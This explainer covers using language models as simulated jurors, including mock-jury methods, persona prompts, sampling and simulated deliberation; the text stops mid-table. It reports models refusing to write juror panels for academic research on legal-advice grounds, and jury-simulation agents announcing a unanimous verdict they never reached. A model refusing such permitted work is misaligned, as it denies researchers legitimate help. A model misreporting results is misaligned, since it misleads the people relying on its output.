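# Language models as synthetic jurors: simulating lay legal judgments with demographic personas

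## Mock juries, opinion surveys and the idea of simulated respondents

A synthetic juror is a language model prompted to answer as a juror would. Researchers, trial consultants and some legal scholars use these models in place of mock jurors, who are people who read or watch a trial and give a nonbinding verdict. Often the prompt also describes a person by age, sex, race, party or income and asks the model to answer as that person, which is called persona conditioning. Models are cheaper and faster than human participants, but it is uncertain whether their answers resemble those of real people, and in which respects. The idea grew out of mock-jury experiments and opinion surveys, and understanding those methods makes most of its difficulties easier to see.

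### The mock-jury study

Researchers run mock juries because they can almost never watch real ones. In *Mock Juries, Real Trials*, Ross (2024) explains that statutes in the United Kingdom and Canada restrict jury research, and that courts widely treat the privacy of the jury room as paramount. Ross notes one exception, a programme that gained access to civil juries in Arizona. Other researchers rely on attitude surveys, verdict statistics, post-trial juror questionnaires, and simulation.

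Simulation gives researchers more control than the other methods do. One example is a 2023 experiment by Fraser and colleagues, which Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025) later repeated with language models in *LLMs as Jurors*. Participants read an eight-page transcript of a sexual-assault trial, with opening and closing statements, testimony and juror instructions. Different participants read different versions, 24 in all, which varied the defendant's race (Black or White) and job (dentist or landscaper), the number of accusers (one or five) and the time between the event and the complaint (5, 20 or 35 years). When researchers assign the versions at random, a systematic difference in participants' answers must come from the feature that changed. That difference is called a treatment effect.

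Participants gave a verdict and rated the probability of guilt from 0 to 100. Of these participants, 49% convicted, and the mean rating was 58.82. Both measures were higher with five accusers than with one, and with a White defendant than with a Black one, while occupation and delay had no robust effect. The verdict is the outcome that matters in court, but the rating can detect shifts too small to change a verdict. *Mock Jurors' Determinations of Guilt in Sexual Offences Involving Male Victims* (Millar, Weare and Willmott, 2025) reviewed 21 studies, of which five used only a verdict, seven used only a scale and nine used both.

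Scholars use the method to find out whether things that should not matter, such as a defendant's race or newspaper coverage before trial, do matter, and whether jurors understand what judges tell them. Governments also read the results. Litigators who can pay use mock trials to try out a case before the real one. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) cites a law firm's estimate of $8,000 to $30,000 for focus groups, a trial consultancy's estimate of $10,000 to $60,000 for a mock trial, and a 2005 article's figure of around $50,000 for a complete one. A 2004 estimate put the cost of a survey to the US federal government at $65,000, and a federal agency that wants to question ten or more people must first get clearance, with a 60-day public comment period. These figures are rough, and some come from firms in the trade or are about two decades old, but they explain why a nearly free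 substitute would interest people who now do without mock trials or surveys.

### Weaknesses of mock juries

Researchers usually check synthetic jurors' answers against those of human mock jurors, so any flaw in the mock-jury method also affects that comparison.

The oldest complaint about mock jury studies concerns who takes part and how the trial is presented. *The Ecological Validity of Jury Simulations* (Bornstein, 1999) reviewed the first twenty years of the field's main American journal and found 113 simulations. Of these, 65% used students as jurors, 55% presented the trial in writing, and two used live actors. The share using students had grown over time. These choices seldom changed the results, however. Students reached different verdicts from other adults in only 5 of 26 comparisons, usually more lenient ones, and the medium had an effect in only 3 of 11, in conflicting directions.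 Many newer studies recruit online, and *Perceptions of Multiple Perpetrator Rape in the Courtroom*, a 2025 online experiment, cites evidence that online and in-person samples give similar results. Unrepresentative samples are therefore probably among the milder problems with mock jury research.

Bornstein's review also describes a 1980 study of a hypothetical murder trial in which nine demographic variables together accounted for 8% of the variance in mock jurors' verdicts. A later review called demographics modest predictors at best. Their effect also depends on the case. Women often convict more than men in rape trials, but one study of a murder trial found no difference. If age, sex and race are such weak predictors of how a person will vote, a persona built from them gives a model little basis for predicting a verdict, and a model whose verdicts change sharply with the persona is probably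 exaggerating the effect of demographics.

Another limit of mock juries, which more funding cannot remove, is that their verdicts have no consequences. Bornstein and McCabe (2005), in *Jurors of the Absurd?*, found only five studies that tested whether this matters, and their results conflict. In the most realistic study, from 1974, Diamond and Zeisel seated two extra juries at each of ten criminal trials in a federal court in Illinois. The extra jurors sat through the whole trial, received the standard fee and deliberated, but knew that their verdict would not count. They tended to convict more often than the real juries. In 1977 Wilson and Donnerstein had students judge a fellow student accused of stealing an exam, and those who believed the case was real convicted more often. A third study found no difference, and in the other two the effect depended on other features of the case. Courts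 have given this limit more weight than the evidence supports. In *Lockhart v. McCree* (1986), the US Supreme Court discounted simulations suggesting that juries screened for willingness to impose the death penalty convict more readily. One of its reasons was that the participants were "not actual jurors sworn under oath".

None of the 21 studies that Millar and colleagues reviewed included jury deliberation. Researchers defend the omission by citing evidence that at most 15% of jurors change their minds in the jury room, as *Admissibility of Prior Sexual History Evidence*, another 2025 mock-juror study, does. That defence is fair for lopsided cases but not for close ones. If 49% of individuals would convict, as in the Fraser experiment, twelve people drawn at random would agree on a first ballot about once in two thousand trials, and a jury split six to six can only become unanimous if half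 its members switch.

Ross describes a British dispute that shows how much this matters in practice. Surveys of real jurors after trial found that hardly any believed common myths about rape. A review of mock-jury studies, on which the Scottish Government relied, found "overwhelming evidence" that jurors do believe them. Most of the studies in that review had no deliberation and no realistic trial. A simulation that copied mock jurors perfectly would reproduce the review's finding, whether or not it is true of real jurors.

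### How a language model comes to answer as somebody

A language model computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far. This probability is written p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁), where xₙ is the next token and x₁, …, xₙ₋₁ are the tokens before it. The program draws a token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities come from training, in which developers feed the model enormous quantities of writing and adjust it to improve its predictions.

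*Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) illustrates how context changes which word a language model is likely to produce next. After "Can you come", "home" is likely and "bananas" is not, but after "Can you eat" the opposite is true. Similarly, starting a prompt with the persona "I am a strong Republican" changes which words are likely much later in the text, because people who write such things tend to continue in certain ways. The researchers had GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, continue the self-description of a young, upper-class, conservative Republican who was about to list four words for Democrats. It produced "liberal", "socialist", "communist" and "atheist". For an old, poor, liberal Democrat, it produced "liberal", "young", "female" and "poor".

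Because a language model samples its tokens at random, the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. Sessions run through a developer interface also keep no memory of earlier ones, so no answer can influence another, and Arbel therefore treats each session as a separate experimental subject. But all the answers come from one model, so averaging a thousand of them evens out chance variation without removing any error that the model makes every time.

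Argyle and colleagues, whose paper came out in a journal in 2023, turned this into a sampling method and called it silicon sampling: write a backstory for each participant in a real survey, run the model once per backstory, and treat the results as a sample. The purpose was to fix a known distortion. Let V be an answer (their case was a vote, but a verdict would do) and B a backstory. The share of people giving that answer is

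P(V) = Σ P(V | B) · P(B), summed over all backstories.

A model trained on internet text has a skewed P(B), the mix of people it represents, because people who write online are not a cross-section of the public. Silicon sampling corrects this by using the P(B) of a representative survey, in this case the American National Election Studies. It does not correct P(V | B), the model's estimate of how a given sort of person answers. If that estimate is wrong, the sample will be wrong even when the mix of people is representative.

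"Out of One, Many" defines algorithmic fidelity as the degree to which the relationships among ideas, attitudes and social context in a model's output mirror those in particular human groups. It proposes four criteria: readers cannot tell the generated answers from human ones; readers can infer the persona from the answer; the answer follows naturally from the prompt in form, tone and content; and the patterns linking demographics, attitudes and behaviour match those in human data. The fourth is the one that matters for verdicts. The first is easier to satisfy than it sounds. When 2,873 people judged lists of words describing the two parties, they took 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's to be human. This shows that GPT-3's lists were plausible, but it doesn't show that they were accurate. The paper sets no numerical thresholds. It claims fidelity only for American politics and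 requires anyone using the method elsewhere to check it first for that subject and those groups.

Results since then have been mixed. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) re-examined one of the original studies to see whether choices such as the model and its settings could change the conclusions. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) found that samples from GPT 5.4 still differ meaningfully from human ones. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a review of 25 studies, which found that simulated responses were faithful for some outcomes but distorted groups in others.

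### Five targets

Whether a simulation works depends on its target, the human quantity it is meant to estimate. Jury research has five targets.

| Target | A jury example |
|---|---|
| Average | The share of mock jurors who would convict this defendant |
| Spread | How far apart their guilt ratings lie |
| Treatment effect | How many points the rating rises with five accusers instead of one |
| One person's answer | Whether a particular member of the jury pool would vote to acquit |
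| A jury's verdict | Whether twelve people, after deliberating, would convict, acquit or deadlock |

A model can match human jurors' average rating but get the treatment effect wrong, or the reverse. Suppose it rates guilt ten points too high in both versions of a case. Its average is off by ten, but its treatment effect, the difference between the two versions, is exactly right because the errors cancel. If it instead rates guilt five points too high in one version and five too low in the other, its average across equal numbers of ratings for each version is exactly right, but its treatment effect is off by ten.

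In the Sun experiment, models matched people on some targets but not others. Three models from 2024 gave a mean guilt rating of about 64, close to the human mean of about 59, but they convicted only 21% of the time, against 49% for people. Their ratings also varied less, with standard deviations between 2.7 and 11.8, depending on the model, compared with 22 to 32 for people. Extra accusers raised guilt ratings for both models and people, but a shorter reporting delay raised them for the models and made almost no difference to people. Checking only the mean rating would have missed most of these differences. The models are now old, so their scores don't show how current ones would perform, but the five targets remain separate even for a better model.

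The last two rows of the table are harder than the others. Argyle and colleagues say that fidelity to a group does not mean a model can simulate a specific individual. The 8% figure suggests why, since even exact predictions of how each demographic group votes would reveal little about an individual juror. Predicting a jury's verdict requires the spread of individual views, which determines how divided the twelve jurors are when deliberation begins, and an account of who then gives way to whom.

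### Simulating jurors and replacing them

Using a synthetic juror to estimate what people would decide is different from letting an AI system decide the case. UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025) describes a mock robbery trial in which ChatGPT, Claude and Grok served as the jury. The law school, at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, held the trial on October 24, 2025, but set it in 2036 under an imaginary AI Criminal Justice Act. The defendant, "Henry Justus", was a Black 17-year-old accused of helping in a robbery by standing menacingly behind the victim. Law students argued the case live, and the three chatbots received the proceedings as text and deliberated in rounds. ChatGPT initially leaned towards conviction, but the chatbots unanimously acquitted Justus for lack of proof that he shared the robber's intent.

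Joseph Kennedy, the law professor who designed the exercise, had represented the defendant in the real juvenile case it was based on. The judge in that case convicted quickly, and the state's Court of Appeals affirmed. The contrast made the event striking, but it compares only one run of three chatbots with one judge, and neither proceeding had a human jury.

Whether the acquittal is a success depends on the AI's purpose. An AI that decides cases should reach correct and legitimate verdicts, and a careful acquittal on thin evidence may be exactly what the law requires. A synthetic juror should reach the verdict that people would reach, so if most human juries would convict Justus, as Kennedy half expects, the acquittal is an error even if it is legally sounder.

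Some of the objections raised afterwards apply both to replacing jurors with AI and to simulating them. Eisha Jain, a law professor on the panel, said that jurors draw on their own lives rather than articulating arguments, and doubted that the chatbots would ever consider acquitting against the evidence because the case should not be in a criminal court. In UNC School of Law's *From Brainstorming to Juror?* (2025), the law student Eli Lynn complained that all three chatbots got stuck on whether mere presence makes someone an accomplice and ignored whether Justus knew the others involved. A simulation with these habits would misrepresent how juries deliberate even if it predicted the verdict correctly. Kennedy thinks AI should not serve on criminal juries because people whose liberty is at stake want and need other people to judge them. This objection applies only to replacing jurors, because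 a synthetic juror used only to estimate opinion does not decide anyone's case.

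## How a simulated juror and a simulated jury are built

Anyone who builds a synthetic juror has to choose a population, draw people from it, describe each of them to the model, present the case and the law, and ask for a verdict or a rating. The builder then repeats this many times and combines the answers. Published simulations differ at every step, and some easily overlooked choices can change the conviction rate by tens of percentage points. Simulating a jury adds a less reliable step, because the builder must also decide how the twelve jurors deliberate.

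### Whose answers, and where the profiles come from

A trial consultant usually wants to simulate the people liable for jury service in one district, while a researcher repeating an experiment wants to simulate its participants. Neither group is the general public. US courts exclude non-citizens, for instance, and lawyers remove some of the remaining candidates before trial. In the formula behind silicon sampling, the choice of population sets P(B), the mix of people whose answers the simulation adds up.

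Some simulations deliberately use a mix of jurors that matches no real jury pool. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 write juror profiles whose politics ran evenly from −5 (most conservative) to +5 (most liberal), then used 20 models to simulate those jurors' verdicts in 500 invented criminal cases. The even spread suits Wu's purpose of seeing how ideology and a defendant's background change the verdict. It would be a poor way to estimate how many people would convict, because it gives jurors at the far ends of the scale as much weight as moderates, even if such jurors are rare in the actual pool.

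Juror profiles can come from a dataset with one row per real person, from published census tables, or from the language model itself, which can invent them. The dataset is the safest source because each row keeps one person's traits together. Census tables often give totals for only one or two traits at a time. A program that draws age, schooling and occupation separately from such totals will match every total but occasionally produce an implausible combination, such as a 19-year-old surgeon.

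### When the models invented the jury pool

In *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, Harrington and Stillwell (2026) first asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 for panels of twenty jurors resembling a US federal jury pool, before settling on a better method. They did this at the University of Oklahoma's law school in the spring and early summer of 2025. Each simulated juror rated how incriminating a confession was, from 0 to 10. The scenarios came from Supreme Court cases about joint trials, in which one defendant's confession may also damage the other defendant.

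Often there was no panel to examine because the models refused the request. In April and early May, Claude declined most requests, even when the prompt described the work as academic research. Gemini refused less often but sometimes returned a blank or a vague warning about misuse. By June, GPT-4o seldom refused, though it still attached disclaimers to some answers. The usual stated reason for refusing was that the request might be for legal advice. Refusals waste time, and if a model declines more often for certain cases or jurors, they also skew the sample.

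The panels that the models did produce were strange. One juror was 102 years old and worked part-time as a marine biologist and part-time as a DJ. Another was Michael Scott, the lead character of the television comedy *The Office*, described as a white man in his forties from Scranton, Pennsylvania, who managed a mid-sized paper company. Others included an "abolitionist podcaster", a climate justice advocate and a nonbinary herbalist and performance artist from rural Montana. Harrington and Stillwell accepted that such people could sit on juries but objected that they appeared too often, since real jury pools consist largely of people like shop workers, delivery drivers and office administrators.

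They attribute this to the models' preference for memorable characters. The prompt may also have contributed, because it asked for twenty distinct and diverse jurors. When a model writes a whole panel in one response, the earlier jurors are in its context, which pushes it to make the next one different.

To correct the panels, Harrington and Stillwell added software that repeatedly generated profiles and kept or discarded them according to how well they matched population targets. A second tool looked up figures from sources such as the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics and gave them to the model, for example that 13% of the population is Black and that most adults have no college degree. Postal clerks and nursing assistants replaced the "quantum physicist" and the "grief doula", and the share of nonbinary jurors fell to about one in fifty.

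The filtering did not change how the jurors reasoned. A Latina nurse was still more likely to raise discrimination, and a white veteran still tended to stress law and order. In the silicon-sampling formula, the filter had improved P(B) but left unchanged P(V | B), the model's distribution of answers for a given sort of person. This evidence is anecdotal, since Harrington and Stillwell noticed the patterns informally and give no counts, and it comes from old model versions that are no longer available through the usual interfaces. It still shows why a panel that looks realistic may not give realistic answers. For their main comparison, they gave newer models the demographic profiles of real mock jurors instead of invented ones.

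### Describing the juror and presenting the case

A persona can be just a list of traits, such as the five in Harrington and Stillwell's template: sex, ethnicity, political affiliation, income and education. A list is easy to audit, and the builder can change one trait while keeping the others fixed. But it leaves the model to fill in everything else about the person, probably with whatever its training text associates with those five traits.

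A backstory fills some of the gaps in advance. Arbel gives a sample persona called Mary Alvarez, a 61-year-old Hispanic woman with a high-school education, a job, a house, a Mainline Protestant faith and a lean towards the Democrats. These details are a trait list written out in sentences, but the description also calls her warm and compassionate, assigns her an IQ of 102, and suggests that, because she is married without children, she may direct a nurturing nature towards her partner. These additions seem to be guesses from her demographics. Nothing in the prompt separates them from facts about her, so a backstory can build in the stereotypes it seems to replace.

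An interview transcript avoids the guesswork because a real person supplies the detail. However, it requires an interview for each juror, and if the interviewer asked about crime or the police, the model may only need to repeat an answer from the transcript. Richer personas also may not make the answers more accurate. Arbel ran the negligence and consent experiments both with and without personas, and any builder can run the same check.

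The wording of the task also matters. Arbel instructs the model to answer as the character. Harrington and Stillwell first describe the model as an engine that "predicts how incriminating evidence appears" to jurors, then ask how much the evidence increases "your likelihood" of finding the defendant guilty. Their prompt therefore mixes predicting someone else's judgment with role-play. A model might well give different numbers for the two, which makes it harder to know which one the researcher has measured.

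The model is then given the case. To allow comparison with human mock jurors, it should get exactly the text they got, including the instructions on the law. Harrington and Stillwell's cases are about a paragraph long and tell the juror to treat the confession as credible, which removes a judgment that real jurors would have to make. Wu gives each juror a list of possible charges and asks for the most serious one that the evidence supports, or a verdict of not guilty. In Wu's study, GPT-5.4 also wrote the cases, the defendants' backgrounds and their courtroom statements, and a practising lawyer reviewed the cases and statements. The review guards against cases that make no legal sense, but models may still find model-written trials easier or more clear-cut than real trials, where testimony is messy.

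It is better to avoid famous cases, because a model trained on accounts of a trial can reproduce its outcome. Arbel points out that the same applies to published experiments, whose results may be in the training data. Comparing a model's answers to two versions of an unfamiliar case is a better test than asking for a verdict in a famous one.

### One juror from profile to record

Here is an invented example. The builder draws profile 173 from a survey of jury-eligible adults and sends the model this prompt:

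> Answer as the person described below would, even if you think the law points to a different answer. She is a 46-year-old Hispanic woman who lives in Ohio. She has a high-school diploma, drives a school bus, and has a household income of $50,000 to $75,000. She is a political independent. Prosecutors have charged Daniel Reed with burglary. Somebody broke into a hardware shop at 2 a.m. and took power tools worth $3,000. A neighbour saw a man leave and picked Reed out of a set of photographs the next day. Two weeks later police found one of the tools in Reed's garage. Reed says he bought it for cash at a flea market. His sister says he spent the night of the burglary at her house. The prosecution must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. If it has not, you must vote not guilty. Give (1) your verdict, guilty or not guilty; (2) the probability from 0 to 100 that Reed committed the burglary;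 and (3) one sentence explaining your verdict.

Suppose that the model answers "not guilty", gives a probability of 65, and explains that the tool looks bad but people do buy things at flea markets and it was dark. The builder's program stores the following:

| Field | Recorded value |
|---|---|
| Profile | 173 |
| Case version | One eyewitness |
| Model, version and date | As used for this run |
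| Temperature | 1 |
| Run | 1 of 20 |
| Verdict | Not guilty |
| Probability of guilt | 65 |
| Reason | "The tool looks bad, but..." |

It is useful to ask for both a verdict and a rating of how likely guilt is, because a juror can think a defendant is probably guilty and still have a reasonable doubt. A language model generates text in order, so a reason given after the verdict cannot have shaped it, unless the model reasoned privately before answering. Asking for the reason first lets it influence the verdict, which may make the simulated juror more careful than the person it represents.

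The builder now runs the same prompt nineteen more times. If seven of the twenty answers are "guilty", that 35% measures only how the model's answers vary when the prompt stays the same, not how many women like this would convict. To measure a treatment effect, the builder writes a second version with two eyewitnesses, keeps every other word the same, and starts new sessions.

### Sampling, temperature and separate sessions

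Some models provide the probability of each possible next word, so one call can replace the twenty calls. If "guilty" has a probability of 0.42 and "not guilty" 0.28, with the rest going to other words, the share for guilty is 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.28), or 60%. These probabilities are not available for many of the strongest models, so Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, put the same question to each of six models 100 times and counted the answers. If the true share is 50%, an estimate from 100 answers has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

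How much the repeated answers vary depends on temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the program draws a word. If the original probability of answer i is pᵢ and the temperature is T, the new probability is

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T), summed over all possible answers.

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so a model that gives "guilty" a 60% probability produces that verdict 60% of the time. At 0.2, the setting Wu used where a model allowed it, the same model produces "guilty" 88% of the time, and near zero it always does. Wu chose the low setting for consistency, which is reasonable for comparing conditions. It is a bad choice for a builder who wants the spread of human opinion, because it turns a divided juror into a nearly certain one. This arithmetic applies when the verdict is the first thing the model writes. A model that reasons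 at length first makes many small random draws before the verdict, and their combined effect is hard to work out.

Raising the temperature does not solve this, because the added variation in a model's answers for one persona may not resemble the disagreement between real people who fit the description.

Each answer should come from a fresh session. Arbel argues that a model shown two versions of a case together can infer that the researcher expects a difference, or can make its second answer consistent with the first. Arbel therefore assigned conditions at random across separate sessions that shared no information. In a replication of law professor Christopher Jaeger's negligence experiment, each persona judged four versions of an accident in four separate sessions. Jaeger's human participants had each judged all four versions and could compare them. Using separate sessions protects against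 harmonised answers but departs slightly from Jaeger's procedure.

Some outputs will be unusable. In that replication, Arbel required answers in a strict format, ran a second automated pass over answers that didn't follow it, and treated the remaining failures as missing. This left 5,529 of the 5,544 planned answers. Wu had the model check each verdict against its stated reasons and regenerated any that didn't match. Regenerating verdicts makes the data more consistent, but people sometimes vote against their own reasoning, and a simulation that removes such votes can't measure how often this happens.

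The main mistake when combining the answers is treating repeated runs as extra people. If a hundred personas are each asked twenty times, the margin of error should reflect the hundred distinct profiles, not the 2,000 verdicts. Every individual answer is also worth keeping, because an average alone can't show whether the jurors agreed with one another, which matters a great deal for a jury.

### From first votes to a verdict

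In real juries, the side that leads on the first vote usually wins. Devine, Clayton and colleagues (2001), in *Jury Decision Making*, trace this finding to Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel, who interviewed jurors from 225 trials for a 1966 book and found that the majority on the first ballot won more than 90% of the time. Kalven and Zeisel concluded that deliberation hardly matters. Devine and colleagues reply that reversals in one trial out of ten add up to many trials.

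*A Jury of One* (Waters and Hans, 2009) uses newer data, from questionnaires that jurors filled in after the verdict in 367 felony trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC. When at least eight of twelve jurors first voted to convict, the jury convicted 89% of the time. When a majority that large first voted to acquit, the jury acquitted 87% of the time. Juries that first split six to six or seven to five still reached a verdict in 80% of cases.

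Jurors often discuss the case a good deal before their first vote, though, so that vote is not quite the opinion they brought into the room. On a six-point scale from the very start of deliberation to the very end, jurors placed the first vote at 3.0 on average. About a quarter of them said they changed their minds during deliberation, more than at any other stage of the trial. A synthetic juror who has read the case alone is therefore at an earlier point in the process than a real juror casting a first vote.

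A unanimous verdict can also hide disagreement. Waters and Hans asked jurors what they would have decided as a one-person jury. Depending on how they measured the verdict, between 38% and 54% of juries had at least one member who, deciding alone, would have chosen the other verdict. Most of these dissenters gave in to the majority. Those who favoured acquittal hung the jury 35% of the time, compared with 12.5% of the time for those who favoured conviction. A simulation that records only final votes would miss the jurors who disagreed but gave in.

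Jury researchers have a simple tool for getting from votes to verdicts, which Devine and colleagues credit to the psychologist J. H. Davis. It is called a social decision scheme: a list that gives, for every possible first vote, the chance of each verdict. Let p be the share of potential jurors who favour conviction. If twelve of them are drawn at random and vote independently, the chance that exactly k vote to convict is

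P(k) = C(12, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ,

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of twelve. Multiply each P(k) by the chance that a jury with k votes for conviction ends up convicting, add the products, and the result is the conviction rate for juries.

Small errors in p grow on the way. The table gives the chance of each kind of first vote, rounded to whole percentages:

| Share of jurors favouring conviction | 7 or more of 12 for conviction | 6 to 6 | 7 or more of 12 for acquittal |
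|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 16% | 18% | 67% |
| 50% | 39% | 23% | 39% |
| 60% | 67% | 18% | 16% |

If a simulation produces a 40% conviction rate when the true rate is 50%, it is off by ten points for individual jurors and by 23 points for majorities to convict on twelve-person juries. The relative gap is wider for strong majorities of the kind in Waters and Hans's data. Eight or more jurors would vote to convict in 19% of juries at a 50% rate, but in only 6% at 40%. In the Sun experiment, 49% of people convicted, but only 21% of the models' answers were for conviction. Juries of twelve drawn from the human group would have a majority for conviction about 36% of the time, compared with about 0.5% for juries drawn from the models' answers.

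With 100 answers, the margin of error is ten points either way, so chance alone can move an estimate across the table's full range. More runs reduce this error but don't correct the model's own bias.

The calculation assumes that jurors are independent random draws from one pool, but real jurors are not. Lawyers choose who sits, and jurors' opinions move closer together when they talk before the first vote. Pools also differ from place to place. Suppose half of all juries come from places where 30% of people favour conviction and half from places where 70% do. Average support for conviction is still 50%, but a majority for conviction now occurs 46% of the time instead of 39%, and six-to-six splits drop from 23% to 8%.

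Human first-vote data also help least in evenly balanced cases, where a simulation would be most useful. In such a case, 61% of juries would start at six to six or seven to five. Waters and Hans report that most juries that start this way reach a verdict, but they don't report which verdict, so the builder of a simulated jury has to guess.

### Letting the agents deliberate

An alternative to a decision scheme is to put twelve synthetic jurors into a shared conversation and let them argue. Programmers use the term "agents" for models set up to act and exchange messages this way. The results so far depend heavily on how the builder arranges the discussion.

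The best comparison with people comes from Shao (2026), *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*. Shao took 100 recorded online discussions in which small groups, typically of about four people, tried to solve a logic puzzle by choosing which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. For each participant, Shao created an agent that started from that person's pre-discussion answer. The agents ran on a DeepSeek model in two modes, an ordinary chat mode and one that reasons before replying.

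The agents reached full agreement far more often than people did. In the 45 groups where every human had spoken, 51% of the human groups ended with identical answers, compared with 85% of the chat groups and 96% of the reasoning groups. Across all 100 groups, about a fifth of the people never posted a message, whereas agents were almost never silent. Devine and colleagues note that a few people on larger juries also say little or nothing. The human rate of full agreement ranged from 24% to 57% depending on how Shao counted silent members and unsubmitted answers, so the comparison among groups where everyone spoke is fairer.

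Shao then hid the agents' messages from one another. Agreement among the chat agents fell from 87% to 31%, so most of it had come from the conversation. Among the reasoning agents, it fell only from 100% to 91%. The reasoning agents mostly agreed without discussion, presumably because they were copies of one model working on the same puzzle. This directly violates the independence assumption, and no rule about who speaks when would fix it. Agreement also did not indicate that an answer was right. On a disguised version of the puzzle, the reasoning groups agreed 99% of the time, and 74% of all groups settled on a wrong answer.

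Shao also replayed a classroom discussion about the ethics of using AI in hiring, a question with no correct answer, and the agents changed their opinions less readily than the students had. With only five groups and 20 people, this result is tentative. A jury's task partly resembles both the logic puzzle and the ethics discussion, since jurors dispute facts as well as what counts as a reasonable doubt.

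Agents were also stubborn in the only simulation covered here with a full jury of twelve. *12 Angry AI Agents* (Ersoz, 2026) recreated the 1957 film in which a lone juror gradually persuades eleven others to acquit. Each agent received a character from the film, with biases, favourite arguments and, in most runs, an opening vote. Of 18 runs, 17 ended in a hung jury, whereas Waters and Hans estimate that only about 6% of criminal juries in US state courts hang.

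Ersoz treats the result as the dissenter's failure to persuade the others. But the majority of eleven never obtained a conviction, which is at least as odd compared with real juries. The set-up partly explains this, because the personas started with assigned votes and a run counted as hung once three polls in a row showed no change. The only verdict, an acquittal, came after Ersoz removed the assigned votes. Adding an instruction to weigh all the evidence fairly raised the average number of changed votes per run from two to six with Meta's Llama-4-Scout, but left it at one with GPT-4o. Ersoz suspects that GPT-4o's heavier training on human feedback makes it rigid, but the two models differ in many other ways, so comparing them doesn't show whether that is the cause. Both models are now old, each combination had only three runs, and no human jury heard the same case.

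In the transcripts, agents (mostly those running on Llama) sometimes announced a unanimous verdict that the jury had not reached, and some wrote "THE END" as if finishing a script. A builder should therefore poll every juror separately and ignore what the foreman declares.

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested much newer models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, and studied only one part of deliberation, the influence of a reported majority. They borrowed the design from Solomon Asch, the psychologist whose 1950s experiments had people judge the length of lines after hearing several others give the same wrong answer. The models chose the word that best fills a gap in a sentence, first alone and then after reading that one, two, five or ten other participants had all picked the word that the model had chosen less often. The conformity shift is sₙ − s₀, where s₀ is how often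 the model picks that word alone and sₙ is how often it does so after reading the choices of n others.

For words that the model sometimes produced unprompted, the shift averaged 22 percentage points with one other participant and 49 with ten. Almost all of the increase came before the fifth participant. With ten, the shift ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Words with a very different meaning produced practically no shift. These results may not apply to verdicts. If they do, synthetic jurors would readily adopt the other jurors' verdict in close cases, where the model finds both verdicts plausible, but hardly ever in clear ones. How often jurors in the minority keep their verdict could then depend on the choice of model.

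All the invented majorities in that experiment were unanimous. People find a majority much harder to resist when it is unanimous. According to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), conformity in Asch's experiments fell from about 32% to about 5.5% when the participant had a single ally. Similarly, half of the hung juries that Waters and Hans studied had three or more dissenters. A simulated jury also needs to reproduce this effect, so dissenters should be much harder to sway in a ten-to-two split, where each has an ally, than in an eleven-to-one split.

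## What demographic personas change in a model's survey answers

Most of the evidence on persona conditioning comes from surveys and psychology experiments outside law, and the results depend on what the model is predicting. Models have predicted fairly well which version of a message will influence people more, but knowing a person's age, sex, race and politics hardly helps them predict that person's answers. Demographic personas also exaggerate both the agreement within groups and the differences between them.

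### Predicting treatment effects

The best results are for predicting treatment effects. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 70 survey experiments, which had measured 476 treatment effects on 105,165 people in nationally representative American samples. GPT-4 answered as a range of Americans under each condition, and the researchers took the difference in its answers between conditions as the predicted effect. Predicted and real effects correlated at 0.85, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship, and human forecasters did no better.

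In an expanded version of the study, published in *Nature* in 2026, the correlation was still high for experiments whose results were not yet public when the model's training data ended. This suggests that GPT-4 had not simply read about the experiments. The correlation was lower in a second collection of 15 megastudies, which test many treatments at once, but it was still comparable to that of expert forecasters.

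Bickley points out in a commentary on the *Nature* paper that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. The correlation between predicted and real effects doesn't reflect this error, since it would still be 1 if every prediction were exactly double the real effect. A lawyer could therefore use such a simulation to learn which of two opening statements works better, but not whether the difference is large enough to matter.

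Results from other collections of experiments are more mixed. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) summarises work by Cui and colleagues on 156 experiments in psychology and management. Depending on the model, the simulations reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects. They also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. This is partly to be expected when simulated answers vary too little, because even a tiny difference between two conditions can then be statistically significant. On socially sensitive topics such as race and gender, the replication rate fell from 77% to 42%. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy over 276 field experiments, but lower accuracy on those about ethnicity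 and social norms. This weakness matters for jury research, which often varies the race of the defendant.

These successes are weak evidence that the personas were realistic. The forecasts average over many simulated people, and the average can be right even if the model cannot predict which people would give which answers.

### Five facts about a person, or two hours of talk

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested how much a fuller description helps. They first ran the study with GPT-4o and reran it in November 2026 with Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each of 1,052 American adults about their lives and their views on current issues. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a widely used survey of American attitudes and circumstances, took a personality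 test, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

For each participant, the model received one kind of description and predicted 150 survey answers that the researchers had withheld. In the rerun, Opus 5.5 scored as follows:

| What the model knew about the person | Survey answers predicted correctly |
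|---|---|
| Age, sex, race, party and ideology | 60.4% |
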